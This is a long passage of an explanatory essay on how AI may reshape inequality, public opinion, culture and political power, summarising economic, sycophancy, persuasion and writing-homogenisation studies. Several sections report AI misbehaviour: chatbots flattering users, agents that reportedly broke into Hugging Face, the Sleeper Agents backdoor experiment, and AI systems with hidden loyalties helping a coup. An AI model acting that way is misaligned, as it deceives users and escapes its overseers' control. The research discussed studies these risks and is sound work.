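Even partial automation could reorganise society. The economist Branko Milanovic, who studies global inequality, expects AI to make production more capital-intensive without lowering the rate of profit enough to offset this, so a larger share of national income would go to owners of capital. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, he describes four classes that might result in rich countries.

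The bottom class is a "surplus population" whose skills are obsolete, or who would need five years or more of retraining. They live on a minimum income and cheap streamed entertainment. The next class up is service workers whom AI can't yet replace, who earn low to moderate wages and are always at risk of falling into the class below. Above them is what Milanovic calls the homoploutic class, people in the top tenth for both income from capital and income from work. They make up about 3% of Americans today, and could grow in number because they have high salaries to invest. The top class is the "techno-lords", possibly thousands of people with extraordinary wealth.

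Milanovic compares the resulting society, which has no middle class, to pre-industrial societies. He expects it to be unstable, so the richest countries could become more turbulent than countries with less AI. He thinks a surplus population of 15–20% of the labour force would cause political trouble even if the state paid everyone enough to live on. The techno-lords might also be divided, and some could lead the discontented against their rivals, as ambitious men did at the end of the Roman republic.

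Milanovic presents this as a sketch of a possible society and acknowledges its weak points. Companies might invest so much in AI that the rate of profit falls. Progress could also ruin the owners of older businesses, who would then join the discontented. A higher capital share wouldn't necessarily increase inequality if people in the middle owned enough of the capital, but at present most of them don't. According to Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?*, almost 60% of American households receive practically no cash income from capital, as do more than 70% in other advanced countries.

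### Jobs and the labour share so far

Nothing like a surplus population has appeared yet. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied firms' payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

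Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had hired fewer young people but hadn't dismissed more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

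Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it halves after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That adjustment might remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or it might remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, but they kept falling after returning to their earlier position by late 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only about 2 in a large national government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

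Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New recruits are harder to train when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. The Harvard economist David Deming favours this explanation because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young workers.

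Lambert and Schindler, using job advertisements and online professional profiles, likewise found that the link between AI and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment to their payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people generally can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. So remote work probably doesn't explain everything, but the early fall in hiring makes it hard to blame AI alone.

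Figures for recent graduates as a whole are just as hard to interpret. *The Capability Transfer* reports Federal Reserve data showing that 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026. It also cites a survey in which employers planned in the autumn to hire fewer people from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI, and infers that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market.

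Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would mainly have divided young workers from experienced ones. To show that income is moving to owners, we need the labour share. Trammell and Patel cite a recent capital share of up to 44% for American businesses outside farming, which leaves 56% for labour. That capital share is above the historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries, but the figure for the whole American economy is lower and has changed less. Automation would raise capital's share, but so would large companies facing less competition and raising their prices, so the rise can't show how much AI has contributed.

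### What redistribution could change

In the example with an elasticity of 2, owners receive 112 and workers 84. A 25% tax on owners' income would raise 28. If the state gave all of it to workers, workers would have 112 and owners 84, close to the original division. Giving workers a quarter of the capital would have the same effect.

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) considers three policies. A guaranteed income would support people who lose their jobs, though he doubts that money alone would satisfy them. The state could give every citizen shares in the top AI companies but forbid their sale. Or it could nationalise the companies and pay the profits to citizens through a fund. The shares and the fund would spread income in much the same way, but nationalisation would also give the state control over what the companies do.

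Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They recognise that capital can move to countries with lower taxes. An investor who made all new investments in such a country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital there if returns were 5% a year, but only about a year if returns were 100%. Countries would therefore have to coordinate, at a time when the country that attracted the most capital might become too powerful for the others to punish.

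Albrecht thinks the tax could hurt workers even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the state takes half, an investment has to earn 8% before anyone will fund it. Projects that would have earned 6% don't happen, so workers have less equipment and earn less. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it matters less under full automation, when they would depend mainly on the payments. Trammell and Patel admit the tax would still slow growth then. A flat tax on spending, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but it also wouldn't stop ownership of capital from becoming more concentrated.

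Each of these policies works best in countries that have AI profits to tax. The economist Noreena Hertz asks who will pay the citizens of countries with no leading AI companies if AI takes their jobs and the profits go to California or Shenzhen. Such a country could tax what its people spend on AI, but it would have no claim on most of the profits without an international agreement.

### Wealth and political agency

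Great wealth buys influence, but it doesn't automatically leave other people powerless. According to Trammell and Patel, wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record, including every democracy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, but they can still vote and stand for office.

People can also control capital together without owning any individually. Social Europe reports that about half of Norwegian households receive practically no cash income from capital. But Norwegians elect the parliament that decides what to do with the country's oil fund, so a family with no shares has more say over that money than a small shareholder usually has over a company.

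Trammell and Patel think that redistribution would become easier if democracy lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but that reason would disappear if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than high salaries.

It is harder to say whether democracy would last, because workers won many of their political rights when employers and states needed them. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI might spread widely. But that is a poor foundation for democracy. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government might respond by controlling its population more tightly. Existing rights are a better reason for hope,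 because citizens can vote to tax capital or take shares in it while employers still need their labour.

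## How AI pushes cultures and opinions apart or together

Whether citizens vote to tax capital depends on what they believe and whom they trust, and they increasingly get facts, arguments and wording from AI. Citizens may find it harder to agree on anything if each person's chatbot supports what that person already thinks, but they may start to write and think alike if they all rely on the same few systems.

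*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a new case of an old problem. It compares large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know into something others can use. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing about the drought that caused the rise. A ministry sorts citizens into categories because it can't deal with each one's whole life. These summaries always leave something out. The price of petrol doesn't reflect the harm from carbon emissions unless a government taxes it, and before the 2008 financial crisis central banks watched a few key figures while trouble built up in the housing market.

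A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of text and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

If that is what a model is, asking whether it will rule makes as little sense as asking whether a market price will. The useful questions are whose writing went into the model, what it leaves out, who owns it and who gains. Farrell and colleagues consider talk of superintelligent agents a distraction. They expect power to shift towards people who can make full use of these models, and away from those who supply the data or have the models used on them.

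That last claim is harder to defend now than it was in March 2025, because companies have since built agents that make and carry out long plans, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. But the argument about culture doesn't depend on that claim. An agent built on a language model learned from the same text, so someone who fears takeover has just as much reason to ask whose culture it spreads.

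Farrell and colleagues don't predict whether large models will make culture more uniform or break it up. They point out that people had the same argument about markets and bureaucracies. The sociologist Max Weber feared a deadening sameness, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought trade would introduce people to other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to both possibilities.

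### Chatbots that agree with their users

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with. As a result, chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

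Their 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of the experiments. In one, people discussed a real quarrel from their past over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right. In the other, less realistic experiment, people only read an AI's response to an imaginary quarrel, and the difference was larger, at about 62%.

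Political opinions respond similarly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants first rated how strongly they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while talking to a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect.

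Chatbots that push people further in the direction they already lean could divide people who never argue with each other. Suppose one person's support for gun control is 70 out of 100 and another's is 30. If a chatbot moves each of them three points further toward their own side, the gap grows from 40 points to 46.

Customers may not want the obvious remedy, a chatbot that disagrees with them more. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought chatbots that challenged them were highly biased. A company that made its chatbot more challenging would risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't, and those customers would think they were switching to a less biased chatbot.

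Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in opinions mainly to a one-sided choice of facts, and the enjoyment to the validation. A chatbot can therefore push someone towards an extreme without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) isolates this effect in a task where people try to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any even number" and someone guesses "multiples of four". If the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 16, every example fits both the rule and the guess, so none can reveal the mistake, as 6 or 10 would. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one that the researchers had told to confirm the user's guess. The ordinary chatbot's 105 users became 5.4 points more confident on average, though individuals varied a great deal. People who were shown random examples of the true rule saw numbers that didn't fit their guess.

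Better reasoning may not protect the user either. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of an ideally rational person talking to a sycophantic AI. The person suggests a possible pattern in stock market data, and the AI agrees. This makes her more confident, so she proposes a bolder version. The AI agrees again, and eventually she is certain of something false. The severe cases of distorted belief that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude look like the result of such a loop, but they were rare.

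### What happened on Reddit

Experiments can show how a flattering chatbot affects its user, but not whether society as a whole has become more divided. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for that wider effect in millions of comments on the largest political forum on the discussion website Reddit. They scored each comment by how often it used phrases typical of one side or the other in the US Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical commenter into the most extreme 30% of their side.

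The researchers used signs such as length and predictable wording to estimate which comments people had written with AI. These comments tended to lean towards the view in the post they answered. AI help made liberals' replies to other liberals more liberal. It also made their replies to conservatives more moderate, but this effect was much weaker. Division grew mostly among people who seldom commented, who also showed the clearest signs of using AI.

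Even as people's stated positions moved apart, comments became less hostile, including those that people had apparently written themselves. The typical comment after ChatGPT's release was about as toxic as one near the least toxic fifth before it. This is a better outcome than most accounts of polarisation lead us to expect.

But nobody knows for certain which comments involved ChatGPT, and differences between comments from before and after its release may have other causes. Wang and colleagues tested some of these, including the 2022 midterm elections, and think they are unlikely to explain the results.

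Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found a different pattern in two other Reddit forums, where people ask conservatives or liberals questions. They compared comments using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar content should get similar numbers. Between 2019 and 2022, the distance between left-wing and right-wing comments fell by about 88% in the conservative forum and then stayed flat. In the liberal forum, it fell by about 69% and then rose slightly. The two camps had stopped converging before ChatGPT was released, so its release can't have been the cause.

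The two findings don't necessarily conflict. People could use more partisan phrases while the rest of their writing stays much the same. Forums where people go to question the other side may also attract users more willing to listen. Even so, the Reddit evidence is too mixed to show that AI has divided people across the internet.

### Persuasion by campaigns

A sycophantic chatbot follows the user's opinion, but a campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for the campaign's position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something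 non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Before the second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but their results didn't significantly improve.

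The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing false claims.

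A campaign may hardly need the tailored propaganda that many people fear. The AI had a statistically clear lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so a campaign could use the same system on whichever group of voters it most wanted to persuade.

Whether AI persuasion divides people depends on who talks to whom. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose two groups of voters start at 30 and 70. If a single campaign moves both groups up by 1.9 points, the gap stays at 40. If rival campaigns each talk only to their own supporters and move them 1.9 points further from the middle, the gap grows to 43.8. If a campaign focuses on winning over opponents, the gap shrinks. AI is good at this. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48%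 supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

An effect of 1.9 points could still decide a close election, but it came from a long conversation that people were paid to have. Most voters would end the conversation sooner. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, or people might learn to discount them.

AI persuasion could also change how much influence different groups have, even if opinions don't move further apart. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that governments, large companies and rich campaigns could gain most, since they can pay for the best systems and reach the most people. Even with equal access for everyone, the companies that build the systems would still decide which positions the systems will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities that can't afford professional fundraisers. In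 another of the experiments, where people could give away part of a £1 bonus, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

### Separate models for separate groups

Groups could also grow apart because they use different AI systems. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *What will humans become if they lose the agora* predicts that by 2040 each person's AI settings will filter out whatever doesn't suit them and create "individualized realities". There could be eight billion versions of the news, one for each person. This worries the contributor because democracy needs a public square where people discuss the same facts.

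Eight billion different answers from one model wouldn't necessarily offer eight billion perspectives, because they could support different opinions while sharing the same vocabulary, assumptions and blind spots. Two neighbours could each get a flattering case for their own side in the same polished prose.

A more likely division is between a few models that serve particular countries or political parties. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, expects people to use language models as ideological weapons, as they used pamphlets after the invention of printing. He gives Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, as an example. Readers can question a model and compare it with others, which he sees as an advantage over pamphlets because people who try to lie with a model may expose themselves. But he accepts that Grok's makers might manipulate the wider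 culture.

Some people would want partisan models. Wang and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT leaned towards left-libertarian views and, in the United States, towards Democratic positions, which gives conservatives a reason to want an alternative. Partisan models could also shift their users' opinions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its opinions.

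A model with a different culture is harder to build than one with different opinions. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which models trained and tested in Arabic still showed a Western bias. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews earlier research that found people's writing converges in style even when they use models from different companies. A government that wants its own AI may therefore end up with one that avoids certain political topics but otherwise resembles the foreign ones. Harari's Silicon Curtain could still lead people in two blocs to know different things about politics, but it would do less to keep their cultures distinct.

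### How shared models make writing alike

Language models learn which words usually follow others, so they are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data. Farrell and colleagues think this could worsen the sameness Weber feared. For example, if 60 of every 100 texts about a favourite food name pizza and the other 40 name forty different dishes, a system that always suggests the most likely answer will suggest pizza every time. If half of the people who would have named something else accept the suggestion, pizza's share rises from 60% to 80%, and the average share of the other dishes halves.

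Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

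The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 when both groups used it, on a scale where 1 means that the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. A computer program correctly identified the writer's country from the essay 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave emails, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. So the suggestions changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

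The change was also larger for the Indians. When only they used AI, their essays moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' natural style, compared with 0.12 in the other direction when only the Americans used it. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, they wrote more about family gatherings, sweets and gifts, details that would also fit Christmas. In essays about biryani, "rich flavors and spices" replaced details such as the Malabar style of cooking and the lemon pickle on the side.

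Indian participants still finished 35% faster with the suggestions, and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. But the Indians accepted more suggestions, edited them more often and gained less speed from each one. The experiment was small. It also probably understates the effect on other Indians, who start further from the American style, because Indians who do paid online tasks in English may know more about American culture than most Indians do.

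Writers in the same country become more alike too. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories, some after seeing an idea from a language model. The AI ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Each writer therefore has a good reason to use AI, even though readers get less variety when everyone does. The same paper mentions an analysis of 880,000 texts, in which AI kept the main content but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

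*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites evidence that students who enjoy writing tend to add their own thinking to what AI produces, while those who struggle are more likely to copy it whole. Copying would then both narrow the gap between weak and strong writers and make writing more uniform. For example, a weak writer who has a chatbot write her cover letter catches up with a fluent applicant partly by submitting a letter like those of other weak writers.

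### Why claims about whole websites need care

Researchers have also looked for this sameness across the internet, but a common method can mislead them. Many calculate the average similarity between the embeddings of a site's texts each month and check whether it rises after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu show that with some embedding systems, the result depends mostly on the length of the texts. When they cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, the longer versions scored as much more alike, even though the writers and topics were the same.

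Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, but not liberals', became more alike after late 2022. To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which preserved only length. The replacements reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. Answers on two large technical sites in the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange also seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, but they had only become longer, from an average of 103 words to 109 on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure similarity, and rated 10 of them at medium or higher risk of mistaking a change in length for a change in similarity.

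Randomised experiments give stronger evidence. Liu and Shu analysed Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories with three different embedding systems and still found that writers who had seen an AI idea produced more similar stories. Length is unlikely to explain the results in India and the United States, because the essays were about equally long in every group. So there is good evidence that AI makes writing more alike when people use it for a particular task, but much less that it has already made public discussion as a whole more alike.

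### Whether the same answers bring opponents together

People who write alike can still disagree about politics. A shared chatbot might reduce that disagreement by giving both sides the same facts. A Democrat and a Republican who ask it how many people crossed the border last year should get the same number, though their usual news channels might give them different ones.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced information and discuss an issue before giving their opinions again. The chatbots tended to move opinions in the same directions as the polls had, among both Democrats and Republicans, which is reassuring about the quality of their influence. But the polls narrowed the average gap between the parties by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations barely changed it. The gap grew by 0.03 points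 after those conversations, which could easily be chance.

If both sides learn from the same source and move in the same direction by the same amount, they stay equally far apart. Perhaps the polls did more because participants met people who disagreed with them, but the comparison can't confirm that. These ordinary models didn't push the parties apart either, which counts against the simple fear that AI will divide people as well as the simple hope that it will unite them. The sycophantic chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments did make views more extreme, so the outcome may depend heavily on how strongly a company's chatbot tends to agree with its users.

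Chatbots can reduce division when researchers design them to. In an experiment by Walter (2025), described in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), people spent six minutes discussing American support for Ukraine with a version of GPT-4o meant to reduce polarisation. Their positions moved closer together, and some of the effect remained a month later. But the chatbot worked only for certain participants and did little to reduce dislike of the other side.

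Such conversations may work by challenging the assumption that a person's party determines their views. In an experiment with 1,983 Americans, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that polarisation fell when people talked with a member of their own party who disagreed with them or a member of the other party who agreed. Both kinds of conversation contradict that assumption, whereas a chatbot that only recites each side's arguments would not challenge it.

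Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often distrust the usual sources. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and another in which it persuaded people to adopt them. Their findings may explain both results. A believer may have a dozen arguments that friends can't answer, and an AI can respond to all of them in seconds. But it can produce false arguments just as quickly, and few listeners will notice that they are false.

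### Shrinking differences and unequal influence

The clearest evidence that AI makes people more alike is in their writing style and the details they choose to write about. Differences in political opinion grow when a chatbot flatters its users and shrink a little when it is set up to bridge a divide. In the one direct test of ordinary chatbots, the gap between the parties barely changed. Wang and colleagues' study is the best evidence that AI has already widened political differences outside experiments, but it covers only one forum.

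In the experiment, the AI tool made Indian writers' work harder to tell from Americans'. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that AI simply magnifies existing differences. If technology multiplies people's existing abilities and intentions, as Toyama claims, we would expect a more powerful tool to make Indian writers' work more distinctively Indian.

But cultures can become more alike while the difference in their influence grows. If Indians move towards American habits more than Americans move towards Indian ones, the two cultures converge, with American culture having more influence on the result. The difference being amplified is then in how much each culture spreads.

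Cultures can converge without people losing agency. People have borrowed food, music and words from one another for as long as they have traded, and an Indian who tries sushi and likes it has gained something. Participants in the experiment were also free to ignore the AI, and they accepted only 12.3% of its suggestions. The concern is about collective agency. Millions of accepted suggestions, each saving a few seconds, could leave descriptions of Diwali with less about worship, without anyone in India having decided on the change or any single writer noticing it. *Memetic Capture* warns about changes of this kind.

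Other designs could preserve more variety. Farrell and colleagues suggest building several models with different perspectives and having them debate, which might also reveal ideas not found in any single culture. A simpler step is to change what a system suggests before it has any information about the writer. In a trial run for the writing experiment, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian details. Indian writers had to supply those details first, while Americans got suggestions that suited them from the start. The company that runs the system decides whether to change that default.

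## How a few people could rule through AI

If a ruler's police, soldiers and officials were all AI systems that obeyed him, people couldn't ignore his orders. He would have more power over them than a company that influences millions of people through its chatbot's defaults, because they can ignore what a chatbot suggests. The AI systems would be doing what the ruler intended, so this wouldn't be an AI takeover, but almost everyone would lose control over what happened to them.

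### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied the government district of Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Most of the elected ministers fled. But civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's transport, water and electricity. Kapp had too few people to run the country, and he gave up after four days.

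Refusal doesn't always protect elected governments. Kapp's men got into Berlin partly because army commanders wouldn't fire on fellow soldiers. One person's refusal may also achieve little. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army went in without him.

Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take this point from *The Logic of Political Survival*, by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues. The size of the coalition affects how a ruler governs. Suppose he has $1 billion to keep his supporters loyal. If he needs ten million of them, he can give each only $100, so he may do better to build hospitals that they can all use. If he needs a hundred,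 he can give each $10 million and neglect everyone else.

A large coalition also gives more people the chance to refuse. Suppose an illegal order must pass through 20 officers, each with a 5% chance of stopping it. The chance that they all obey is 0.95^20, or about 36%. It is about 90% with two officers and less than 1% with 100. Real officers don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and fear of punishment can make them all obey. Even so, a ruler who needs only two people can choose them carefully and pay them well.

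### When AI does the work

AI could reduce the coalition a ruler needs to the few people who direct and maintain the machines. Drones could replace police officers, who may hesitate to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Strikes would lose their force too. Kapp needed Berlin's electricians, but a ruler with automated power stations could keep the electricity on without them. The "intelligence curse" concerns a government's reasons for looking after its people, while replacing soldiers and officials with AI would affect whether it could rule without the people's consent.

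According to *Highlights*, a podcast episode on the researcher Tom Davidson's work, democracies became dominant after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated, informed and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, could reverse that. But although industry made workers harder to ignore, it didn't guarantee them political rights. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both built powerful industries without giving their workers a free vote.

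An army of AI soldiers could be harder for a dictator to misuse than a human one, if its developers have reliably trained the AI to reject unlawful orders. Human soldiers differ, so some may obey an order that others refuse, but copies of the same AI system will probably all respond in much the same way. This protection lasts only until somebody retrains or replaces the system, so much depends on who is allowed to do that.

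AI could also help a ruler stay in power. Human supporters grow old, change their minds and fall out with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. It could also use AI to search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same surveillance could expose people plotting a coup, unless the plotters control it.

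### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a small group, either outsiders or people already in office, could use AI to seize power. Political scientists call it a self-coup when leaders illegally remove the limits on their own power.

A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He wouldn't need to announce a coup, because he could present each replacement as a way to save money or respond faster to threats. Suppose a court then orders the release of an opposition leader. A human police chief might obey the court over the president, but an AI system that takes its orders from the president would keep the opposition leader in jail. Developers could instead train government systems to follow the law, but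 those systems would still have to decide what the law requires when the president and the court disagree.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. If the army, the police and several ministries all buy systems from that company, he could gain influence over all of them at once. An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), gives some reason to take this seriously. Researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

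The researchers in that experiment chose a simple trigger. A system with a hidden loyalty would have a harder task, because it would need to recognise for itself when it could help its secret master without getting caught. The master would also have to keep his colleagues from finding out. This becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work inside AI companies, because fewer programmers are left to notice and report anything odd.

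Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could give a small group an advantage even if nobody had tampered with them. The leaders of an AI project might be able to set millions of copies to work on strategy, persuasion and weapons research while courts, journalists and rival parties had only weaker systems. Davidson and his co-authors worry particularly about AI that speeds up AI research, because the leading project could then pull far ahead before others understood what had happened. Keeping a dangerous model from the public for safety reasons can add to the problem, since the policy that protects people from criminals also leaves a few insiders with a system nobody else has.

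None of this would work yet on the scale that a coup requires. As long as robots fail at routine physical tasks, a ruler will need people for jobs such as guarding prisons, and those people can refuse. Automating the bureaucracy is easier, so a president could gain control over taxes, permits and surveillance well before he could do without soldiers. Coups rarely succeed in long-established democracies, but part of the reason is that plotters expect soldiers and officials to refuse, and automation could remove that obstacle.

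### Economic and military leads

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a cyberattack, which may disable a conventional army's weapons, could give the attacker control of an automated army's. The attacker could be a foreign enemy, an employee of the company that built the army, or a politician already in power. They also suggest that a company at the technological frontier might build its own automated army. This is the least convincing possibility, since the company would need factories, land and materials, and governments rarely overlook private armies.

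A lead could also grow through the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model in which the size of an economy at time t is

E(t) = e^(tⁿ)

With n = 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If country A is one period ahead of country B on the same path, A's economy is always about 2.7 times as large. With n = 2, the growth rate keeps rising. A's economy is then about 20 times as large as B's when t is 1 and almost 150 times as large when t is 2, though B is still one period behind.

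They expect growth of this kind if AI takes over research and robots build more robots. But in the model, B follows A's path without learning anything from A. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones because they could copy machines and methods that others had paid to invent. Copying may be harder if the leader keeps its best systems secret or gains control of what others need to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to gain that control, including securing rare minerals and sites for power stations, filing huge numbers of patents, and using temporary influence to shape regulations.

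Wealth inequality becomes rule by a few when the owners can stop governments from taxing their companies or breaking them up.

### Who controls the computing power

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI based these estimates on incomplete records of who bought which chips. Google alone held around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it in chips Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

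The companies that own the chips aren't always the ones that make the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
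| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and all five developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This constrains them, because Microsoft might notice a plot inside OpenAI and switch off the machines. Google DeepMind doesn't rent from an outside company, since its parent company owns the chips it uses.

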